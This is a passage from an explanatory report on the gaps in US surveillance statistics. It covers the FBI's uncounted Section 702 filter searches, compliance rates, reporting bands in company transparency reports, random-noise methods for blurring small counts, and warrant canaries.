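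In October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff accused the administration of breaking the law and asked it to explain the delay by 6 November, according to VPNLab.io's *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026), which draws on a WIRED report. EPIC requested the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act that month and sued ODNI on 24 November after getting no response. The opinion was still secret on 28 November, according to Rijo's *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (2026).

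The Justice Department gave the relevant congressional committees a classified copy of the 2025 opinion within 45 days. If it did the same in 2026, some members know how serious the problem is, but they can't openly describe it to colleagues or voters, who have only the published counts.

### Whether a 90 per cent fall shows that the reforms worked

Those counts have been central to the argument over renewal. Opponents of a warrant requirement point out that the FBI's reported searches about Americans fell by more than 90 per cent in 2024, the year Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, and conclude that its reforms worked. That conclusion depends on the actual number of searches having fallen too, on the Act having caused the fall, and on Americans being better protected as a result.

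The reported number of search terms fell from 57,094 to 5,518 under the same counting rule. It rose in 2025 but was still 87 per cent lower than two years earlier.

Actual searches may not have fallen as steeply, because searches made through the filter went uncounted. If agents used it to look up the same number of Americans in both years, the true percentage fall was smaller. It would be 77 per cent with 10,000 uncounted terms a year, and 48 per cent with 50,000. To cancel the fall, filter searches would need to have risen by more than 51,000 terms in one year. That seems unlikely, because agents had to run an ordinary search first and then choose each participant individually. The decline was probably real, but nobody can say how large it was.

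The Justice Department told the Board's staff of anecdotal evidence that FBI personnel were reading through Section 702 material manually instead of running queries. That would lower the query count without necessarily reducing how much of Americans' correspondence they read.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the Act caused the fall. President Biden signed the Act on 20 April 2024, almost five months into the reporting year. The FISA Court had already described the decline in searches as "striking" on 4 April. Several of the Act's best-known rules were already FBI policy. Agents had needed to opt in to Section 702 searches since 2021, and since September 2023 they had needed to write a justification before searching and get a lawyer's approval for every batch job.

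Batch job records suggest that the FBI's own policy caused much of the fall in queries. Figures in the Inspector General's report show 62 approved batch jobs in the year to November 2023. Only one of them came after August, and the FBI ran no more through February 2024, before the Act existed. A batch can hold hundreds of terms, so this change alone could have removed many thousands of queries from the total. If the 62 jobs had averaged 400 terms associated with Americans, they would have accounted for nearly half of the later fall. The real average is unknown, because the FBI could not tell the Board's staff how many queries it had run in batches before 2024. It ran 673 queries in batches in 2024.

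The Act did add requirements, chiefly that every search about an American be approved and audited, and these may well have reduced searches further. But the Inspector General did not try to measure the effect of any single reform, because the FBI had adopted so many within a few years.

Fewer searches also don't necessarily mean better protection, since agents may be avoiding useful ones. Several witnesses told the Inspector General they had heard people call the penalties for a mistake "FISA jail". This evidence is rather thin, because none of the witnesses who ran searches themselves said they were reluctant to do so. The total also doesn't show which Americans the FBI looks for. Searches on sensitive subjects, such as politicians, journalists and religious organisations, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI attributed the increase to operational need and to staff becoming more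 familiar with the rules, but it had not formally studied the reasons.

The better defence of the reforms is the quality of searches. NSD's reviews found tens of thousands of improper queries from batch jobs between 2019 and 2021. The Inspector General reports that NSD has found only two batch queries that failed the legal standard since the FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for every batch. Of 9,089 recorded searches about Americans in the year after the Act, 68 failed the standard. In 37 of those the agent had mistyped the term, in 13 the agent had searched more broadly than permitted, and in 18 the agent lacked enough facts to justify the search. This is strong evidence that the FBI has stopped running improper searches on the old scale, at least among the searches it records.

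Goitein (2026), a critic at the Brennan Center, testified in January 2026 that the court's opinions and the Inspector General's report suggest a lower rate of violations, but added "an enormous caveat" because nobody had tracked or audited use of the filter. The Brennan Center describes the filter as a systemic violation of the 2024 Act. Its writers argued in Just Security, before the press reported on the March 2026 opinion, that similar tools may exist in other FBI systems or at other agencies. The press coverage gives their suspicion some support.

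The Brennan Center's main objection is that searching for an American's messages without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment, whether the FBI does it five thousand times or three million. It adds that a smaller total makes a warrant rule more practical, since officials used to warn that 200,000 searches a year would overwhelm the courts. George Croner, a former NSA lawyer, has long opposed a warrant requirement because he thinks it would obstruct searches that agents need. The number of searches affects how many applications the courts would face, but it doesn't settle the constitutional question, although both sides sometimes write as if it did.

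### What a 98.9 per cent compliance rate leaves out

Defenders of the programme also cite compliance rates of 98 or 99 per cent. The figures differ slightly because they have different denominators, and because some measure compliance with only the querying standard while others cover all the rules, including those on prior approval. Under the querying standard, an agent must be looking for foreign intelligence, must have specific facts that make finding it reasonably likely, and must not search more broadly than necessary.

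| Searches reviewed | Test | Failures | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews summarised in the court's April 2023 opinion | Querying standard | about 1.8% | 98.2% |
| Reviews summarised in the April 2024 opinion | Querying standard | about 4.2% | 95.8% |
| Reviews summarised in the September 2024 opinion | Querying standard | about 1.1% | 98.9% |
| 19,364 searches in 17 FBI field divisions, August 2023 to October 2024 | Querying standard | 171 | 99.1% |
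| 9,089 searches labelled as about Americans, April 2024 to April 2025 | Querying standard | 68 | 99.3% |
| The same 9,089 searches | All rules | 127 | 98.6% |
| 10,667 searches labelled as about foreigners, in selected offices | All rules | 149 | 98.6% |

The FISA Court said that about 1.1 per cent of the queries in its September 2024 summary had failed the standard, which implies a compliance rate of about 98.9 per cent. Both rates cover only the queries that NSD had reviewed, at a selection of offices and over short periods, not all FBI queries or all queries about Americans. Rates from such samples can vary widely. In one of the 17 field divisions, 46 of 396 queries (11.6 per cent) failed, while several others had no failures. The Board's staff warn against reading a trend into these figures. They note that one analyst's mistakes raised the error rate for December 2023 to May 2024 from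 1.61 to 5.29 per cent.

The 98.6 per cent figure for searches about Americans has a better basis, because NSD reviewed every search the FBI had labelled that way. The count of 9,089 includes repeated searches, so it is larger than the yearly totals of distinct terms. The Inspector General did not check individual searches and relied on NSD's legal judgements. NSD is independent of the FBI, but it represents the government before the FISA Court.

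None of these denominators includes the unrecorded filter searches. Agents probably broke the approval rule whenever they used the filter to look up an American, since the filter never prompted them to get approval. If they did so 1,000 times during the year that the Inspector General examined, compliance with all the rules would fall from 98.6 to about 89 per cent, and 10,000 such searches would lower it to about 47 per cent. Compliance with the querying standard alone could stay close to 99 per cent, because NSD believes that most filter searches would have met it. So the rate might be nearly right about how often agents had good reasons to search, while greatly overstating how often they followed the safeguards Congress had just enacted.

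Wrong labels create a smaller gap. When an agent labels a search about an American as foreign, the search is left out of both the yearly count and the full audit. NSD found 66 such searches in its reviews, or 0.6 per cent of the searches labelled as foreign, and one person working from outdated guidance was responsible for 37 of them. The FBI also makes the opposite mistake, and did so more often in the figures the court received. A December 2024 report listed 2,275 searches about Americans, 56 searches wrongly labelled as foreign and 261 wrongly labelled as American. But NSD reviews only some of the searches labelled as foreign, so it cannot find every mislabelled one.

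The full audit may not last, because the Act required it only until 20 April 2026 at the latest. The Inspector General urged NSD to continue it regardless, and the FBI replied that it would keep working with NSD to review all searches about Americans. If NSD returned to sampling, later compliance rates would again depend on which offices it visited.

### Missing letters in the totals for Congress

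An earlier failure to count was easier to measure because agents had left written records. In March 2007, the Justice Department's Inspector General published a review, ordered by Congress, of the FBI's use of national security letters. At the time, the FBI prepared its totals for Congress from a headquarters database that depended on field offices to send in the details of each letter.

The Inspector General's staff compared the letters in 77 investigative case files at four field offices with the entries in the database. The files contained about 17 per cent more letters, and 22 per cent more requests for information, than the database recorded. The report concluded that the totals sent to Congress had significantly understated the FBI's use of this power. Late reporting and data entry mistakes had made the problem worse.

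The database contained about 143,000 requests for 2003 to 2005. If the same shortfall applied across the country, the FBI had left out about 31,000 requests, but four offices out of 56 are too few to make that estimate reliable. The review still gave Congress an idea of the size of the error, which it has never had for the filter. Agents who sent a letter normally kept a copy in the case file, so the reviewers could check the database against those copies. There was no second record for the filter, so NSD could reason about what agents had probably done but could not draw a sample.

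### Surveillance that no law requires anyone to count

The rules allow many omissions. The most important concerns surveillance under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981 and which still governs most American intelligence collection abroad. FISA generally applies when the government collects communications inside the United States, compels an American company to help, or targets an American. When the NSA taps a foreign cable from outside the country to listen to foreigners, it usually relies on the executive order. This collection doesn't need approval from the FISA Court, and ODNI's yearly report has no equivalent figures for its targets or for searches about Americans.

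The FISA figures leave out what the agencies collect from foreign cables. That collection can include Americans' messages, since an email between two people in Chicago may pass through a server in Europe. Readers therefore can't tell from a rise or fall in the FISA figures whether the government as a whole is collecting more or less. If the agencies moved some of their collection from Section 702 to foreign cables, the reported number of targets would fall even though the agencies were watching the same people.

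In February 2022 the CIA released a partly declassified letter from Wyden and Senator Martin Heinrich about a bulk collection programme that the agency ran under the order. According to an accompanying document from the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, CIA analysts who searched the material for information about Americans were reminded that they needed a foreign intelligence purpose, but did not have to record it. Even with a public count of those searches, readers could have learned little about whether they were justified. The total number of unmasking requests is one of the few published figures that cover this material at all, because it includes requests relating to intelligence reports from every source.

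The FBI also doesn't count its internal refusals. Its Deputy Director must personally approve searches about American politicians, political organisations and the news media. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, told the Inspector General that he had turned down several requests, and another witness remembered "two or three". The FBI keeps records only of the requests it approves. Without records of refusals, overseers can't tell whether the Deputy Director's approval is a serious check or a formality. The Inspector General recommended recording them and suggested that a spreadsheet would be enough. The FBI declined, saying this would take extra resources without giving Americans more privacy.

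### The number of Americans whose messages are swept in

Incidental collection is the agencies' term for picking up Americans' messages to and from foreign targets. The government has never published an estimate of its size, though this is perhaps the most basic fact about the Section 702 programme for an American reader. The number of targets, 349,823, is no substitute, because one target might never contact an American while another might run a hotel that hundreds of Americans email each year.

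Wyden and Senator Mark Udall asked for an estimate in 2011. Officials later appeared willing to provide one, but in June 2017 Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that producing an accurate and meaningful figure remained infeasible. The government's main difficulty is that an email address seldom shows its owner's nationality. To find out, analysts would have to investigate people they otherwise had no interest in, which would itself intrude on Americans' privacy. The work would also take analysts away from their other duties.

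The privacy objection is reasonable, but it applies most strongly to an exact count of citizens, and a rougher estimate would still be useful. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board proposed that the NSA count things it could observe more easily, such as telephone calls with one end in the United States. Location is an imperfect guide to nationality, since such a count would include a French tourist in Boston and miss an American student in Paris. It would still show whether the total was closer to thousands or to millions.

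The NSA has also sampled this collection before. In 2011, when the FISA Court was considering whether one part of the programme was lawful, the agency's analysts manually reviewed about 50,000 internet transactions. From that sample, the court concluded that the NSA might be acquiring as many as 56,000 wholly domestic communications a year, out of more than 250 million internet communications in total. Although the sample was tiny compared with the whole collection, the estimate was precise enough for the judge to find that part of the programme unlawful as it then stood. The analysts did have an easier task than establishing nationality, because they had to decide only whether everyone in a conversation was in the United States.

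The only other public evidence comes from a leak. In July 2014 the Washington Post examined about 160,000 intercepted conversations supplied by Snowden and found that nine in ten account holders were not targets. Nearly half of the files contained details that the NSA had marked as belonging to Americans. The Post could not show that this material was typical of the whole collection, so the proportions are not a national estimate, but they make it hard to believe that incidental collection is rare.

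Researchers have since proposed cryptographic methods that could produce an estimate without exposing individual accounts to analysts. These methods would weaken the privacy objection, but someone would still have to choose a workable test for who counts as an American.

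## Number bands in company reports and other ways to blur a count

When the government wants a foreigner's Gmail messages or iCloud photos, it usually orders Google or Apple to hand them over, so the company knows how many orders it received and how many accounts they covered. Company figures can therefore show how surveillance is spread across services, which ODNI's national totals can't. But the law lets a company under a nondisclosure order publish only a band, such as 0–499, that contains the true number.

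### The four formats in the law

The rule, section 1874 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, offers companies four formats. In each, the company reports the number of demands and, separately, the number of "customer selectors", such as email addresses, that the demands target. "Content" means the substance of a message, and "non-content" means data such as the sender, recipient and date.

| Report | Band width | What the company may separate | Period and delay |
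|---|---|---|---|
| Half-yearly | 1,000 | NSLs, FISA content orders and FISA non-content orders; selectors targeted for non-content data, by legal power | NSLs: the previous 180 days. FISA: 180 days that ended at least 180 days before publication; 540 days' wait for a new order on a new service |
| Half-yearly | 500 | NSLs, FISA content orders and FISA non-content orders | The same |
| Half-yearly | 250 | Nothing: one total for all demands and one for all selectors | The previous 180 days |
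| Yearly | 100 | Nothing: one total for all demands and one for all selectors | One year that ended at least a year before publication |

Companies can report in narrower bands if they give up detail about the kind of demand. A small email provider might receive 150 national security letters, 40 FISA orders for content and 10 for other data in half a year. In bands of 500, it would publish 0–499 three times, and its customers would know only that the total was between 0 and 1,497. In bands of 250, it would publish a single 0–249, much closer to the true total of 200. Combining the figures would lose no detail, because customers could not learn the mix from three identical bands. But if a company as large as Apple combined its figures, its customers could no longer tell how many accounts the FBI had asked about by letter, without a judge, and how many the government had searched for messages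 and photos.

A company has to choose one format for any given set of demands, which prevents readers from combining formats to narrow the count. If a provider published a yearly total of 200–299 and half-yearly totals of 0–249 and 250–499, readers could tell that the second half-year had at least 250 demands, so the first had at most 49. The resulting range of 0–49 is half the width of the narrowest band the law allows. This is a form of differencing, which means subtracting one known or published figure from another to uncover a hidden one.

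The bands have been the same since 2015. A 2018 correction changed only the law's punctuation and wording. A 2024 amendment to the neighbouring section 1873, which covers the government's own statistics, took effect on 1 January 2025. Among other things, it requires the FBI to give congressional committees a quarterly count of its U.S. person queries. It doesn't change what companies may publish.

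### How the bands came out of a settlement

Google began to publish ranges for national security letters in 2013, after talks with the government. Google explained in its *Transparency Report* that the FBI, the Justice Department and other agencies were worried that exact numbers might reveal information about investigations. Companies still could not publish anything about FISA orders until after Snowden's disclosures in June, which included documents on how the NSA obtained data from large American internet companies. Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn asked the FISA Court for permission to publish figures so they could show customers how limited the demands were.

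The Justice Department settled with the five companies in January 2014. It let them report in bands of 1,000 if they separated national security letters from FISA orders, or in bands of 250 if they combined the two. They also had to wait two years before reporting the first order on a new service. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* describes this as the end of a complete ban on reporting national security demands. That is right about FISA orders but wrong about letters, because Google had published ranges for them the year before.

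Brad Smith, then Microsoft's general counsel, wrote that the company could now present "a comprehensive picture" of these demands despite some remaining constraints, SecurityWeek reported. Today, Microsoft says it disagrees with the limits. Apple also says it would like to be more specific.

Congress took longer to act. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters* lists four bills from 2013 and 2014 that would have let recipients publish reports on the letters they received. One passed the House, but none became law. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 put the terms of the settlement into law, added the bands of 500 and 100, and cut the wait for new services to 540 days. That December, Google recalculated all its old figures in the narrower bands. A section of *HR 7901* (2026), a bill introduced in the House, would allow more detailed aggregate reporting.

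### What the largest recipients' bands show

Apple, Microsoft and Google use bands of 500. Among AI companies, OpenAI reports all its national security demands together in bands of 250, and Anthropic uses yearly bands of 100.

| Company and period | FISA content orders | Accounts | FISA non-content orders | Accounts | NSLs | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, July–December 2025 | 500–999 | 77,500–77,999 | 500–999 | 61,500–61,999 | 0–499 | 1,500–1,999 |
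| Microsoft, January–June 2025 | 0–499 | 33,500–33,999 | 0–499 | 0–499 | 0–499 | 500–999 |
| Google, July–December 2023 | 0–499 | 118,000–118,499 | 0–499 | 31,500–31,999 | 500–999 | 2,000–2,499 |

| Company and period | All national security demands | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 0–249 | 0–249 |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 0–99 | 0–99 |

A band of 500 adds very little uncertainty to a large number. Google's range of 118,000–118,499 accounts fixes the total to within half a per cent. In the first half of 2009 the range was 2,000–2,499, so the number of accounts grew by a factor of between 47 and 59 in under fifteen years.

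Changes from one report to the next are less certain, because either number could lie anywhere in its band. Apple reported 75,500–75,999 accounts under FISA content orders for the first half of 2025, and 77,500–77,999 for the second. The increase was between 1,501 and 2,499, or about 2 to 3 per cent. The number of content orders was in the 500–999 band both times, so it could have risen or fallen by up to 499, or stayed the same.

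Readers can also divide one band by another to estimate the number of accounts per order. Apple's content orders covered between 78 and 156 accounts each on average. UK regulations also set bands 500 wide, and Apple reports 2,000–2,499 British warrants for 2,000–2,499 accounts, or roughly one account per warrant. Britain therefore sent Apple at least twice as many demands for content as the FISA Court's system did, but they covered about a thirtieth as many accounts. Section 702 probably explains most of the difference, because a single directive under it can cover thousands of foreigners' accounts. Microsoft's and Google's orders fall in the lowest band, so the division gives only a minimum of 67 accounts per order for Microsoft and 236 for Google.

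These figures don't show each company's share of the national total. Google's 118,000 accounts equal about 44 per cent of the roughly 268,600 Section 702 targets that ODNI's figures imply for 2023, but Google may count several accounts for one foreigner whom ODNI counts once, and its content orders may come from other parts of FISA. Adding up the companies' figures doesn't give the number of people either, since a person with an iPhone and a Gmail address can appear in both Apple's and Google's reports. Microsoft warns that its own figure probably overstates the number of people, because it counts each customer's accounts separately.

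If individual orders replace Section 702 collection after March 2027, the number of orders at each company could rise while the number of accounts falls. Because of the reporting delays, a company that separates FISA orders from letters can't publish figures for the first half of 2027 until the end of that year.

### Errors larger than a band

A range that looks precise can still be wrong. Google first reported 18,500–18,999 accounts under FISA content orders for the first half of 2016. It raised this to 25,000–25,499 in September 2017, according to its list of corrections, and by early 2025 its table listed 22,500–22,999. The first correction was thirteen times the width of the band. The width shows only how much the law hides, and readers have no comparable guide to how carefully the company counted.

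Microsoft made a more public mistake in April 2017, when it announced that it had received 1,000–1,499 FISA orders for content in the first half of 2016, up from 0–499 in the previous half-year. Fortune (2017) reported the figures. BetaNews' *Microsoft transparency report reveals first National Security Letter* mentioned a doubling of FISA orders in its headline and later added a correction from Microsoft. Microsoft's summary of its next report gave 0–499 for the first half of 2016.

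A careful reader might have suspected an error, though only Microsoft could find out what had gone wrong. The number of accounts had fallen by about 5,500 while orders had apparently jumped. A thousand orders in half a year would also have been remarkably many for one company, since ODNI counted only 1,437 probable-cause orders for all of 2017.

### Where the bands are nearly empty

Bands are much less useful for small numbers. With bands 1,000 wide, a rise from 10 to 990 doesn't show, but a rise from 999 to 1,000 moves the company into a new band and looks significant. When Google's content orders dropped from 500–999 in late 2018 to 0–499 in early 2019, the actual fall could have been one order or several hundred.

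Adding up companies' counts increases the uncertainty. If ten firms each report 0–499, their total is somewhere between 0 and 4,990. Bellon, Haller and colleagues (2024) attempted such a sum in *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters*. They collected reports from 55 American companies, of which 41 gave information about NSLs, and found that the vast majority were in the lowest band. Telephone companies such as AT&T and Verizon were among the few exceptions.

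The government's count of letters was higher than the sum of the upper limits of all the company ranges, which means many letters must have gone to recipients outside the sample, probably including banks and credit agencies. After 2013, the midpoints of the company ranges rose and fell with the government's total, with a correlation of 0.77. This is mildly reassuring, but the correlation rests on fewer than ten yearly figures, and the number of companies that reported changed during that time.

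OpenAI's reports make it easy to see how much a band conceals, because they give exact counts of ordinary government requests alongside the band for national security demands. OpenAI reported 71 ordinary requests in the second half of 2024 and 309 a year later. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 for the first half of 2026, an elevenfold rise in eighteen months. If national security demands had grown just as fast, from 20 to 220, the published band would have stayed at 0–249.

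Anthropic's band has a lower ceiling than OpenAI's because Anthropic chose a different format, so the bands don't show whether it receives fewer demands. Anthropic also reported 0–99 for 2023. Under this format, it can't publish a figure for 2025 until the end of December 2026, and by then its number of users may be very different.

Companies that have received no demands have no gag order to obey, so they can say so. Thirteen of the 41 companies that Bellon and colleagues studied stated that they had never received an NSL. Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, has reported "None" for every half-year from 2020 to June 2025. If it ever switched to 0–249, the change would suggest to customers that it had received a demand, even though the band includes zero.

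### How an exact count could expose a case

Reporting small numbers exactly is a problem for the government because it can tip off a surveillance target. Suppose an email service with 400 customers has never received a FISA order. A foreign intelligence officer opens an account in July, and the service then reports exactly one order for July to December. The officer can't be certain that the order concerns him, but he has good reason to stop using the account.

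Official totals can make it easier to work out who received an order. ODNI reports one pen register order with one target for 2025. If companies could publish exact counts for each legal power, any provider that listed a pen register order for that year would reveal that it had received that order. A target who used the service would have strong grounds to suspect that the order concerned him, although neither figure includes a name.

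Published letters also make differencing possible. When the FBI lifts the gag on a national security letter, Google publishes the letter and raises the bottom of the band. In October 2016, after the first such release, Google changed its range for the second half of 2015 from 0–499 to 1–499, and by early 2025 the range was 12–499. Raising the bottom of the band is harmless because the twelve letters are already public. But if Google had published an exact total of 13, readers could subtract the twelve and know that one letter was still secret.

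Information can also leak through the file numbers on NSLs, which companies often leave visible when they publish a letter. Bellon and colleagues plotted these numbers against the letters' dates, found that they mostly rose over time, and suggested that the FBI assigns them consecutively. Google's list includes a letter from January 2018 numbered 437342 and one from July 2019 numbered 489207. If they are right, the FBI opened about 52,000 files in those seventeen months.

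That is far more than the number of letters the government reported, and Bellon and colleagues couldn't explain the gap. The file numbers seemed to match the number of requests for information more closely, even though a letter with several requests should need only one number. A visible serial number is a serious weakness for anyone trying to keep a total secret, however wide the bands are.

### The mosaic argument

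The usual defence of bands is the mosaic argument, according to which published facts that reveal nothing on their own can help to form a picture when combined. The argument has five steps.

1. Foreign intelligence services and terrorist groups read company reports and compare them with what they already know.
2. An exact count can then reveal something about a particular case, or show which services the government watches.
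3. Adversaries would use that knowledge to avoid surveillance, for example by moving to another service.
4. The harm would outweigh the benefit of exact figures to the public.
5. Bands of the width the law requires prevent the harm, and narrower ones would not.

Adversaries almost certainly read the reports. Five researchers at one university collected the figures of 55 companies, and an intelligence service could do the same at almost no cost. It would also know things the researchers did not, such as which accounts its own officers use.

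The comparison reveals more when the number is small. The officer with the new email account learns a lot when a count goes from zero to one, but he would learn nothing useful if Google replaced 118,000–118,499 accounts with an exact figure. Such comparisons are therefore a strong reason to blur small counts but a very weak reason to blur large ones.

Adversaries might well change services if they saw a small count, since switching email providers is easy. But they can already choose a provider that reports "None", so bands don't hide the safest-looking services from them. Criminals can also read OpenAI's exact count of 75 ordinary requests for content in the second half of 2025, and the police still seem able to do their work. The government could fairly reply that foreign intelligence services are more patient than most criminals and that its investigations of them can last for decades.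 That would justify more caution about FISA orders than about ordinary warrants, but not necessarily bands 500 wide.

The claim that the harm outweighs the public benefit is the hardest to test, because officials can say that the evidence is secret. Almost any fact could help an adversary who combines it with others, so the same argument could be used against publishing almost anything, including bands. This doesn't make it false, but it is a good reason to expect officials to explain to an independent judge how a particular number would help an adversary, as Twitter demanded in its lawsuit over exact figures.

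The law gives some reason to doubt that bands of 500 are necessary, because it allows bands of 100 if the company combines all the demands it receives into one total and waits a year. The case for 500 must therefore rest on the danger of revealing recent orders or particular kinds of order. That danger is plausible for a provider with one FISA content order, but 500 looks more like a round number from a negotiation than the result of a calculation. The settlement set the width at 1,000 for separated figures, and Congress halved it the following year.

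### One small count under different methods

Bands of equal width are only one way to blur a count. A provider that received 37 demands in half a year (33 letters, three FISA non-content orders and one FISA content order) could use several others. The last column of the table assumes that every category grew tenfold.

| Method | Published for 37 demands | Published for 370 demands |
|---|---|---|
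| Exact counts | 33, 3 and 1 | 330, 30 and 10 |
| Separate bands of 500 | 0–499 three times | 0–499 three times |
| One combined band of 250 | 0–249 | 250–499 |
| Suppression of counts below 10 | 33 letters; FISA figures withheld | 330, 30 and 10 |
| Bands that widen with size | 25–49 | 250–499 |
| Three-year delay | Nothing for three years, then 37 | Nothing for three years, then 370 |
| Random noise with an average error of 10 | Perhaps 45 | Perhaps 362 |

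Suppression publishes larger figures exactly and withholds small ones. It works badly if the provider also publishes a total. Subtracting the 33 letters from the total of 37 shows that the two hidden FISA figures add up to four, and if only one figure were hidden, subtraction would reveal it. Statistical agencies deal with this by also withholding a second figure or the total. The provider also has to withhold zeros. If it printed zeros but left counts from one to nine blank, a blank would show that at least one order had arrived.

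Bands that widen as the count grows might run 0–9, 10–24, 25–49, 50–99, 100–249, 250–499 and so on. Customers could then see a rise from 10 to 990, which the present rule can hide. The lowest band still protects a provider with a single order, because its report looks the same as that of a provider with none or nine. Without a limit on width, however, Google's count of accounts would fall in a band of 100,000–249,999, which gives up accuracy where there is least to protect. Capping the width at 500 would avoid this.

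Delaying publication preserves the exact number but makes it useless for current decisions. No single delay suits every case. On 13 August 2024 the FBI released Google from the gags on two letters, one seven months old and the other thirteen years. A three-year delay would have been too long for the first and far too short for the second.

Companies might not need a new law to try these methods. Section 1874 lets a company publish in some other "time, form, or manner" if the government agrees. So far, though, the large companies report in the standard bands.

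### What random noise protects

Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for adding random noise to statistics, offers the clearest guarantee of any method. The publisher chooses a number ε (epsilon), with smaller values giving more protection. A way of adding noise meets the standard if adding or removing any one case changes the probability of any possible published result by a factor of at most e^ε.

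For a count that one case changes by 1, the publisher can add a random number x from the Laplace distribution, whose density is (ε/2)·e^(−ε|x|). Larger errors in either direction are less likely, and the average size of an error is 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the error averages 10 in size, and one case can change the probability of any result by about 10.5 per cent at most. An outsider who thought it equally likely that a particular order did or did not exist could be at most 52.5 per cent sure either way after seeing the published figure.

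With noise that changes a count by 10 on average, the provider with 37 demands would have a 50 per cent chance of publishing a figure within 7 of the true count and a 95 per cent chance of publishing one within 30. That figure would be rough, but much more informative than 0–499. For Google's 118,000 accounts, an average error of 10 would be trivial. Noise also avoids the boundaries that bands create, so a rise from 999 to 1,000 wouldn't look more important than one from 998 to 999.

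Adding noise usually makes the published figure false, which is awkward in a public report. A band is true as long as the company has counted correctly. With noise, the figure for the provider's one FISA content order would fall below zero about 45 per cent of the time, and the provider would have to publish a negative number or round it up to zero. Customers might accept this from a statistics office, but they may be less forgiving of a company that tells them it received no orders when it did.

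Noise that hides each individual order doesn't hide whether the company receives orders at all, because the protection weakens quickly for a group of orders. Suppose an outsider thinks the company received either 0 orders or 37, with equal probability, and the company publishes a noisy count of 45. That figure is about 40 times as likely if the true count is 37 as if it is 0, so the outsider can be almost 98 per cent sure that the company is receiving orders.

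The guarantee assumes that a single order changes the count by 1, which is true when counting orders but not when counting accounts or identifiers. The government's three business-records orders in 2025 produced about 89,500 identifiers each on average. To hide one order of that size at ε = 0.1, the average error would have to be about 895,000, more than three times the year's total, which would make the published figure useless.

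Repeated reports also weaken the protection. If one order stays active for five years and affects ten half-yearly counts, each with fresh noise at ε = 0.1, the combined guarantee is the weaker ε = 1. The outsider who began at 50 per cent could then reach 73 per cent. A publisher could prevent this by adding more noise to each report, but small counts would soon be too noisy to be useful.

### Whether company reports change conduct

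Better figures would help customers choose a service, but they might not restrain the government. In *The (In)effectiveness of Voluntarily Produced Transparency Reports* (2019), Christopher Parsons, a Canadian surveillance researcher, examined whether telecommunications companies' voluntary reports had changed how companies and governments behaved. He found the reports only partially effective. Companies sometimes added information to their reports, but this did not necessarily lead governments to reveal more about their own activities.

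Bellon and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding that current reporting mechanisms seem effective in preventing abuse of NSLs, partly because letters about Americans have declined since 2010 and gag orders seem to have become shorter. Neither trend is good evidence that the mechanisms prevent abuse. A fall in the number of letters doesn't show whether the remaining ones were justified, and nobody knows how many the FBI would have sent without the reports.

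A further problem, which the researchers acknowledge, is that recent gag orders would look shorter in their data even if gag lengths had not changed. They could measure a gag only after a company had published the letter, so a 2022 letter with a four-year gag was missing from the data, while one with a six-month gag was included. The published letters were also only 0.3 per cent of all those issued from 2015 to 2020, and companies chose which ones to release.

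## Warrant canaries and the legal limits on saying "none"

A company with a warrant canary repeats a dated statement that it has received no secret order, so that customers notice when the statement stops. The name comes from the canaries that miners carried underground because carbon monoxide made the birds ill before it harmed the miners.

### How a company makes the statement hard to fake

Steven Schear suggested the warrant canary in 2002 on the cypherpunks mailing list, a forum for programmers who wanted to protect privacy with cryptography. That year the FBI used the new USA PATRIOT Act to demand that libraries secretly hand over records of what their patrons read, as *Everything you should know about … warrant canaries* (Gilens, 2014) recounts. At about the same time, some librarians put up signs saying that the FBI had not been there and asking readers to watch for the signs' removal,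 according to *Twitter's First Amendment Suit & the Warrant-Canary Question*, a 2014 Just Security article by the civil liberties lawyer Brett Max Kaufman.

The storage company rsync.net brought the idea to the internet in 2006. It signs its notice cryptographically so that customers can check that nobody without the company's private key wrote or altered the text. It includes a recent news headline to show that it did not sign a year's worth of notices in advance, and it posts copies in several countries in case somebody tampers with the main server. *Secrecy and Search and Seizures* (2008), a post on a Harvard blog, describes a storage provider's notice of this kind. In 2014 SpiderOak, another storage company, began requiring three people in different places to sign its notice every six months, so an agency that wanted a false update would have needed all three to cooperate.

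These measures show who issued a statement and roughly when, but not whether it is true. A company's signature is still valid if the company lies or obeys an order to lie. Customers also have to read the wording closely, because a notice that mentions only one kind of order does not rule out that the company has received another kind.

### Whether the government can order a company to lie

Under the legal theory behind warrant canaries, a company that has received no secret orders may publish a notice saying so. If a national security letter then arrives, its gag order forbids the company to disclose that the FBI has asked for records, but it doesn't require the company to publish anything. Repeating the earlier notice would now mean lying to customers. *What is a warrant canary?*, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, points out that the First Amendment protects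 people against compelled speech as well as censorship. On this theory, the government can't make the company repeat the notice, so the company stops publishing it and customers can infer that it has received an order.

The idea that forcing a lie is worse than forcing silence has respectable support. The Supreme Court has long held that the government may not compel people to express a belief. In a 2011 opinion that Kaufman quotes, the appeals judge Robert Sack wrote that compulsion to speak "may well be more strictly limited" than compulsion not to speak. He suggested that Galileo's case would be less infamous if the Church had only forbidden him to say that the earth moves, rather than forcing him to deny it. But Sack wrote separately from the other judges, and he limited the remark to circumstances that were not before the court.

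*Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design* (Wexler 2014) gives the fullest version of the argument. Wexler expects a court to apply strict scrutiny to a forced canary, requiring the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored restriction. A forced canary might not be narrowly tailored, since the government already lets companies report 0–249 demands and could let a company replace its canary with that band. Wexler recognizes the likely reply that switching from "none" to 0–249 reveals the arrival of the first order, which is the fact the gag protects.

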